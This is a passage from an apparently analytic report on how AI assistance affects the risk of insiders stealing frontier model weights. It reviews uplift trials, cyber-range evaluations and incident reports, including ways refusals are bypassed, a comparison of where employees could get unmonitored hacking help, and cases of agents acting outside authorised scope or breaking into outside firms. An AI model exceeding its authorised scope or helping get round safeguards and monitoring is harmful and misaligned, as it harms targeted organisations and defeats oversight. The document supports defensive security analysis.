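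Restricting access still helps in this example, but AI removes much of the benefit. Without AI, the company with 100 people on its access list has 81% fewer capable malicious insiders than the company with 1,000. With AI, it has only 30% fewer, and its total of 1.05 is the same as the company with 1,000 had without AI.

Nobody knows the true share of malicious employees. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, suggested a much more pessimistic figure in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He doubted that the head of any leading AI company has even 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. If 50 people each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, he pointed out, there would be almost a two-thirds chance that at least one of them would. A 2% risk per person is 20 times the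 rate in the example, so using it would multiply every total in the table by 20, but AI would still increase the totals by factors of 5.4 and 1.4.

Other assumptions in the example matter more. One is that skill and motive are independent, so malicious employees are no more skilled than anyone else. The CERT sabotage cases give some reason to doubt this. If half of the malicious employees without access already had the necessary skill, the more restrictive company would start at 1.05, and AI help that raised the share of other employees with that skill to 50% would add nothing.

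The example also ignores detection, so it counts the people who could take the weights, not the thefts that would succeed. It assumes that employees with access need no skill. If they had to get around a rule requiring a second person's approval, or a limit on outgoing data, AI might help them too.

The result depends most on the jump from 5% to 50%. If AI raised the share only to 10%, the total at the more restrictive company would go from 0.195 to 0.29, an increase of about half. Records of past insiders can't show which figure is more realistic, because hardly any of those people had an AI model to ask.

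## How much does AI help non-experts carry out cyberattacks?

In 2025 experiments, AI chatbots only modestly helped people with little hacking experience. By spring 2026, an AI agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools itself) could complete the same test attacks with almost no human input.

These results give only a rough idea of what share of staff without access could get past technical controls with AI help, which was the number that mattered most in the worked example. This is because the main trials with novices used chatbots or AI-written code, and the tests of agents mostly did not include novices.

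### Novices with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had no access to AI, and the other half used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

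Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. They worked through three attack chains, each a series of tasks that builds up to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects on completion were generally not statistically significant.

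A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If, for example, half the participants were novices, each group would have about 39 of them. If around half of those completed the chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points either way, more than the 18 points observed. The margin on the difference between novices' gain and technical participants' gain would be about 31 points, and the observed difference was only 13. The trial therefore gives little reason to conclude either that AI doesn't help novices or that it helps them more than other people.

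The failure on the harder chains is more informative, because if chatbots had enabled non-experts to carry out difficult attacks in 2025, many of the roughly 80 people with AI access would have finished one.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, without helping them equally at every later stage. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, although these differences weren't significant either. Because these figures exclude people who didn't finish, they understate how much AI sped people up if it enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly instead of giving up.

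Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half, about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. A malicious employee would have longer than the participants' one day in the laboratory to find wording that avoids refusals.

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found refusals less of an obstacle. They designed eight tasks that "script kiddies", low-skilled opportunists who attack with simple or borrowed tools, might realistically try. When they broke a task into harmless-looking steps, models rarely refused, even models that flagged the danger in a separate evaluation.

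In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. With the AI code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also favored the AI code but wasn't statistically significant. Weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best performers on average. Part of this improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one attempt often do better on the next without help.

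The two trials together suggest that AI gave novices a small advantage in 2025. A novice employee with a chatbot would have started sooner and perhaps got one step further, but would probably still have failed at anything difficult.

### The same challenges with an AI agent

In June 2026, four researchers from the RAND trial published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had spent up to eight hours on these challenges. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

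A chatbot can't access the target itself, so the user has to run each suggested command, work out which part of the output matters and describe it accurately in the next message. If a novice leaves out the line that explains why a command failed, the chatbot can only guess at the cause. An agent reads the error directly, corrects the command and tries again, as many times as the budget allows.

This matters most in long attacks, because the chance of failure grows with each step. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a novice with a chatbot has an 80% chance of completing each one. The novice's chance of finishing the attack is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%, compared with about 82% if the chance per step were 98%. This partly explains why help with the first few steps did so little to raise completion rates in the 2025 trial.

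However, RAND's retest used newer models as well as an agent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an idea of how much the models alone had improved. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete by themselves had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after the models in the trial, so on that trend it could handle tasks roughly 2.4 times as long. That hardly seems enough to explain the change from near-total failure in eight hours to success in one, so removing the human intermediary probably mattered a great deal.

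A hacking competition held in November 2025, while the RAND trial was still running, also suggests that agents were already useful with the models of the time. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran the event as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants attack deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden strings. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 87 of the 120 active teams with AI agents (73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (46%). But teams were not assigned at random, so those with agents may have been more capable to begin with.

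RAND's retest measured the agent and did not include a new group of novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That inference is reasonable for these challenges because the human contributed so little. They acknowledge that installing and running the software may still intimidate some non-technical users, though a chatbot can help with that too.

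The retest was also easier than a real attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the target is certain to have a weakness, nobody defends it, and finding the string proves that the attack has worked. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using what a different model had left behind on the target, so the headline cost may be slightly too low.

There is very little direct evidence on how much agents help novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent system to attempt challenges from a national competition. The study raises concerns about trusting and depending on the agent, but one student without a comparison group can't show how much the agent added. Repeating RAND's trial with the same kinds of participants and a current agent would answer the question far better than anything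 published so far.

### Experienced testers with an agent

The participants in the best recent experiment with human users already knew how to hack. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people with experience of this work into 20 pairs and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which they chose partly because it rarely interrupted authorised tests with refusals.

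Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network. Only an outer zone was directly exposed to the internet, and the office, operations and core networks were behind a firewall. Experts then scored each valid finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 points for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

| Measure | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
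|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | n/a |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | n/a |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Obtained findings on internal machines | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Acted outside the authorised scope | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and reported more findings. More people with AI also got through the firewall, which matters more for security. Once inside, both groups did about equally well, with findings on roughly eight machines per person, so AI increased breadth mainly by getting more people through the firewall.

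Working alone, the agent scored better than most of the humans, although it never reached an internal machine. It stayed on one application in the outer zone, where it collected many findings that did not help it advance. Several participants saw their agents stall in a similar way and redirected them.

Some of these interventions took little expertise. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and the agent then broke into the internal network. A stubborn novice could have given the same instruction. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. In a different case, a participant noticed from experience that an attack was taking too long, which a novice might not have recognized as a problem, and asked the agent to find out why. The agent adjusted its approach and eventually took full control of an internal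 machine.

AI help also made attacks more alike. Of the 13 AI users who got inside, 12 entered through the same web application. Two of the three people who got in without AI used a different route, which none of the AI users managed to exploit. This modestly helps defenders, because a company that tests its own network with the same model has a fair chance of finding the popular route before attackers do.

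The out-of-scope actions would be a problem for an insider who wanted to stay hidden, because an agent that probes machines at random leaves more traces for a defender to find. Four participants accounted for 87% of these actions, but 11 others with AI also took at least one. In one run, the agent discovered a network that the rules excluded and began testing it without being told to.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together reach a depth of attack that is difficult for either alone. Their evidence that this is difficult for AI alone comes from a single run of one model, and stronger models have since broken into a hardened network without human help.

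### Does AI level skill or multiply it?

If AI levels skill by bringing weak attackers closer to strong ones, a facilities manager with an AI agent would be nearly as dangerous as a security engineer with the same agent. If AI multiplies skill instead, both become more dangerous but the gap between them widens, and the main risk comes from the technical staff whom employers already watch most closely.

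Hack The Box's competition seems to support both answers, depending on the measure. The table compares teams with AI agents with human-only teams at each level of the rankings.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

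Strong teams gained the most speed, but the gain in the share of challenges solved was largest when the comparison included weaker teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones, which fits the speed figures but not the solve rates. Hack The Box warns of a "productivity illusion", in which beginners solve more challenges without learning enough to check the AI's work. This is a serious problem for their employers but less of one for a thief, who only needs the attack to succeed.

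Both columns have weaknesses. The speed figures count only teams that solved a given challenge. The solve-rate ratio must shrink towards the top of the table, because a group that already solves 60% of the challenges cannot solve 3.2 times as many. If the company ranked the two kinds of team separately, the top 5% of AI teams would be only six teams.

Ratios can also mislead because a larger ratio can accompany a smaller absolute gap. On challenges rated "easy", 20.1% of attempts by AI teams succeeded, compared with 5.9% for human-only teams, a ratio of 3.4 and a gap of 14.2 percentage points. On those rated "very easy", the figures were 42.6% and 19.1%, a ratio of only 2.2 but a gap of 23.5 points. The absolute gap matters more to a security team because it tracks how many additional people can succeed.

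The best humans gained no clear advantage from AI in either setting. The top human-only team in the competition solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. In the penetration-testing study, the median score was more than four times higher with AI, but the highest scorer worked without it. AI therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between typical and top performers among these experienced testers. It might not help complete beginners as much, because even the least experienced person in that study had worked on real projects.

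Reports of actual attacks fit multiplication somewhat better. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned of a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC said that AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. Either existing criminals working faster or newcomers using the same tools could produce this pattern, and a victim usually cannot tell which group is responsible.

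Anthropic sees both effects among attackers who use AI. It reports that techniques for moving through a network after the initial break-in are spreading to more people. The most dangerous attackers still stand out for the software they build around a model, which links the stages of an attack so that the attack runs with little human input.

These findings are compatible if AI's effect depends on the difficulty of the attack. When an agent can finish an attack alone, a recruiter and an engineer get much the same result. When the agent gets stuck, an expert is more likely to see why and suggest another approach, so AI widens the gap between experts and non-experts. As models improve, agents can finish more attacks alone.

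### What leading models can do alone

An agent's unaided ability therefore gives a rough minimum for what a novice could achieve with it. AISI tracks this ability through a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

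In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. It later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In a separate study, Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

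The exact rate is uncertain. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and for most of its tasks it relied on experts' estimates of the time needed. It also capped the computing each model could use, so its results understate what the models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

Individual tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must link many steps into a complete attack. "The Last Ones" represents a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" involves an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve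 Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
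| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The agent that solved all of RAND's challenges used Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from the same family, both of which were well behind the leading models by the end of 2026.

Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the earlier ranges do. AISI built the network using standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models found one partly by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its ranges.

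*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At those prices, the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale allows a lone amateur would cover several attempts at a network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing.

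AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in computing added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. Someone who doesn't understand why an attack failed can often pay for a longer run instead.

Some attacks are still too difficult for AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

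AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, and the public can't use them that way. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest model would therefore refuse a novice more often than models probably refused RAND's participants in 2025, although about one request in twelve still gets through in OpenAI's tests. Refusals matter less to someone who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading models.

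The Zero Energy result has other limits. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledged that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. This weakens the test as evidence about outsiders but matters less for insiders, because an employee already has a foothold and a valid login. The range also had only automated defences and no security staff watching it, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection in a company that was looking for them.

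## Would that help carry over to an employee inside an AI company?

AI would probably help an employee with the part of a theft that takes hacking skill, which is getting from their own permissions to someone else's. It would help less with moving terabytes of weights out of the company or avoiding suspicion. The novice trials and AISI's ranges can't confirm this, because none of them tested AI-assisted employees against an AI developer's real controls. The closest evidence comes from a government institute that tested its own systems, a startup that broke into Anthropic's systems, and criminals who used Anthropic's models.

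### Starting with an ordinary employee's access

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the original. The team assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to a machine on the platform and wanted other researchers' data or login credentials. A disloyal researcher would start with that access, as would an outsider who had hijacked a researcher's account.

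AISI tried three methods. In the first, a model only read the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort them. In the other two, the model could test its ideas on the running system, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action.

Both these methods uncovered a flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people clicking on anything. One model found the route for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

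The difference between the methods matters for an insider with little expertise, who couldn't tell which items on a long list of suspected flaws were real, but an agent that can try them finds out. Still, AISI's engineers built the set-up for the automated test, and a security researcher steered the other test, so the exercise doesn't show how far a novice would have got with an ordinary coding agent. The five steps also led from one researcher's work to another's, and a developer may keep its weights behind a much stronger boundary than the one between two colleagues.

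Criminals have made similar jumps in real companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the attackers were outsiders, but many began with stolen credentials, which gave them roughly the access an employee starts with. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, started with one stolen developer token, a digital key that identifies its holder to a system. A developer at the victim company would have had a similar token as part of the job. About three hours later, the attackers had full administrative control of the company's cloud systems.

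Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It observes that the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Anthropic picked the most notable cases it had caught and could not compare the same people with and without AI. Some of the operators also weren't beginners. One member of a Chinese-speaking group was a computing student who had interned at a security company.

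An employee also knows things that those criminals had to discover, such as the names of internal systems and which teams run them. In late 2025, this knowledge would have made up for a weakness in AI models. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that models wrote good individual commands but lost track of the network as a whole and chose poorly when a route was blocked. Models have since improved enough to complete AISI's hardest range alone. But when an agent still gets stuck, someone who knows the network's layout can redirect it without knowing how to hack.

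Colleagues also make the task easier, as they did for the insider in the CERT cases who asked to join a special project. An AI model can help word such a request, but the trust needed to get it approved comes from months of working together.

### What Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems and report flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. The data they reached included salary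 and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Cathedral's draft report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. The company also told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out the failed attempts. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

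The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Post's, relays Anthropic's complaints that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

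For the question of insiders, what the agents reached matters more than the dispute. Many employees can already read a good deal of their company's Slack messages and meeting notes, so the break-in gave Cathedral roughly the access a new recruit starts with. An employee might use the same route to reach other departments' records, which could include technical discussions among teams the employee doesn't belong to. This makes the case more worrying for research know-how than for model weights.

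Cathedral says it held back, so how much further the agents could have gone is unknown. Its team were also specialists, backed by $160 million from investors, so their success is better evidence of what specialists can do with agents than of what an office manager could do.

### From finding the weights to using them

Theft by an insider has several stages, and AI helps more with some than with others. The table assumes an employee with modest technical skill and no authorised access to the weights.

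| Stage | Help from AI | Main remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where the weights are | Small | Few for most staff |
| Gaining further permissions | Large | Strong separation between systems |
| Copying | Small | Rules that require a second person's approval |
| Moving the data out | Moderate | Size of the files and caps on outgoing data |
| Staying unnoticed | Uncertain | Monitoring that the insider can't see or rehearse against |
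| Using what was taken | Moderate | Buyers, computing power and the need for secrecy |

Staff rarely need skill to find the weights, because they can read internal documents or ask someone. An AI model only makes this quicker and more discreet. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets in even the most automated criminal operations, and that choice is easy for an insider.

AI changes most for an insider trying to get past permissions, because what the insider lacked there was expertise. Tight security reduces the number of weaknesses but doesn't guarantee that none remain. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems during a test, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The Next Web (2026) cautioned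 that people disagree about how to interpret such a result, because finding a weakness in a test is different from suffering a breach. Still, the result suggests that an AI developer shouldn't expect its own network to be free of flaws that a strong model could find.

Someone with permission to read a file can copy it with an ordinary command. But if the developer requires a colleague to approve the copy, the insider must either get around that requirement or deceive a colleague.

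The size of the weights is a weaker barrier to theft than it may seem. Anthropic reported that ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and a leading model's weights are roughly that size. But the provider presumably didn't cap its outgoing data as a careful AI developer would. An AI model can suggest ways to disguise a transfer, but it can't reduce the amount of data the insider has to move.

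The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's activity would go unnoticed. During AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Such alerts could stop a theft only if someone read them and acted quickly enough. A developer with only basic alerts would be very vulnerable.

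In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into three outside firms without the firms noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). Anthropic discovered the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, McKerchar wrote in a post for the security company Sophos. He argues that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. This is compatible with what happened at the three firms, but it should not reassure a company that has neglected those fundamentals.

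Outsiders can also rehearse in a way that most employees can't. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software, then rebuild the software until the products no longer did. An attacker can do this privately with products that anyone can buy. An employee can't buy the employer's own monitoring rules, so unless they work in security, they have to experiment on the live system, where each attempt may raise an alert.

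After an employee has stolen a model's weights, AI could help them set up the software to run it, but it can't supply a trustworthy buyer or a safe place to live. These limits matter most to someone who wants money or a career at a competitor. They hardly affect an employee who wants to publish the weights out of anger or principle, because that person only has to upload them.

### One name and few second chances

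A failed attempt does little harm to an outside attacker. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist who worked alone with Claude tracked 42 organisations as targets and got inside at least 14, according to Anthropic. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. When an attempt failed, these attackers lost little more than time and some banned accounts, and they could move on to the next target.

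An employee has only one target and works from an account in their own name. The employer knows where they live, and discovery may mean dismissal, prosecution and the end of their career. A skilled outside attacker with many targets might accept a one-in-three success rate, but few employees would accept those odds against their own employer.

A simple model shows how AI changes the odds for an insider who goes ahead anyway. Suppose each attempt to gain access succeeds with probability *p*. After a failed attempt, the employer identifies the insider with probability *d*, and an insider who isn't identified tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is *p* / [*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)]. The table uses invented values and assumes that AI raises *p* from 10% to 50%.

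| Chance of eventual success | Employer catches 20% of failed attempts | Employer catches 90% of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI (each attempt succeeds 10% of the time) | 36% | 11% |
| With AI (each attempt succeeds 50% of the time) | 83% | 53% |

Better detection of failed attempts cuts the unaided insider's chances of success by more than two-thirds, but the assisted insider's by little more than a third. An unskilled insider without expert help fails more often, which gives the employer more opportunities to catch them.

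An employee's AI agent might make mistakes as easy to notice as those of the agents in the penetration-testing study. But even if AI made failures so conspicuous that the employer caught 90% of them instead of 20%, it would still raise the insider's chance of success from 36% to 53%.

The model does not account for successful attempts that the employer notices in time. If the developer stopped half of them before any data left, every figure in the table would halve, so there is good reason to monitor what people do after they gain access as well as how they gain it. The model also leaves out people who never try. AI does not reduce the penalty for being caught, so fear of losing a well-paid job may still deter most of those who are tempted. That fear could weaken if an employee mistakenly believes a chatbot's assurance that nobody will notice.

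### Can defenders find the weaknesses first?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have advantages that an insider lacks. A security team can give an agent the full source code, let it run for weeks and ignore the alerts it sets off. Once the team fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. AISI fixed the flaw that its models had found, and the model fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000, excluding staff time.

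Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic also lets vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). An AI developer can use its newest model to look for vulnerabilities in its own network before anyone outside has access to the model, a head start few other companies have.

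Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, however. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that partners in its defensive programme had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The following month, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time software makers have before the company publishes details of a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the shorter deadlines to the greater likelihood that someone else will use AI to find the same flaw.

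Even 30 days is much longer than the three hours criminals took to go from one token to full control, and some flaws stay open longer still. According to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, the security firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. The firm said that fixes existed for the five flaws it had named publicly, but that many of the others were still waiting for fixes.

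A developer can't repair a supplier's product itself. 凤凰网 reported that after the Cathedral intrusion, Anthropic disabled the affected business software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it. Disabling a sales tool is workable, but it is harder to disable software that a training run depends on.

The delay before a flaw is repaired is especially a problem with insiders, because some of them can see the company's internal list of unrepaired flaws. An engineer with that access doesn't need a model to find a flaw, only to explain how to use it. Restricting the list to the people doing the repairs would help. However, patching doesn't prevent insiders from misusing permissions that the company granted on purpose.

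## Where can staff get expert AI help that their employer cannot see?

An employee can download an open-weight model and run it at home or on a rented server, where the employer can't see the conversation. The best of these models are about half a year behind the leading ones at hacking, and they rarely refuse requests. The most capable help comes from unreleased models that AI developers run internally, sometimes without the usual safeguards. Using these models should leave records that the employer can read, although Anthropic's experience shows that such records can have gaps.

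| Source of help | Ability at hacking | Refusals | Who can see the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the employee's own hardware | About four to seven months behind the leaders | Few, and removable | Only the employee |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The same | Few, and removable | The employee; the hosting company has payment records |
| Personal account with a rival AI company | Leading models, often restricted for hacking | Many | The rival, and investigators with a court order |
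| Personal account with the employer's own public service | Leading models, often restricted for hacking | Many | The employer, because it runs the service |
| The employer's internal models | Highest | Varies; some versions have no safeguards | The employer, where it keeps logs |

### Personal accounts and rented servers

A personal account hides a conversation from most employers, but not from the company that runs the service. That company can flag dangerous requests, ban the user and hand over records under a court order. Such records became evidence in the Alfozan case, but only after OpenAI's staff had found the recorder.

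Staff at an AI developer may be using an AI service that their employer runs. A Google engineer who consults Gemini from home is still using Google's servers. Staff can avoid this by using a rival's model, and an AI company can hardly treat interest in competitors' products as suspicious. The rival might notice a worrying request but wouldn't necessarily know where the user worked.

Commercial services also restrict their best hacking help, so an employee with an ordinary personal account gets less help with hacking than the model's general ability would suggest. When Anthropic's public model Fable 5 detects a request about hacking, it falls back to Opus 4.8, and so performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic calls breaking these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that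 are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Open-weight models have no equivalent gatekeeper. Their developers can train them to refuse harmful requests, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards. Those safeguards may also be weak in practice. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, but AISI repeated the request until the model complied.

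Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what SaferAI and the government institutes found.

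Hardware is a bigger obstacle than refusals. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each they need 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people would have to rent a server. The server provider would know who was paying but would have no particular reason to examine what the customer was running. The employer would see nothing. An employee who can't set up a server could pay a company that hosts open-weight models, but that company could see the conversation.

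### How far open-weight models lag at hacking

AISI measured the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 tasks at four difficulty levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest usually require more than ten years in the field. It also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. The table adds two later results.

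| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
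| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

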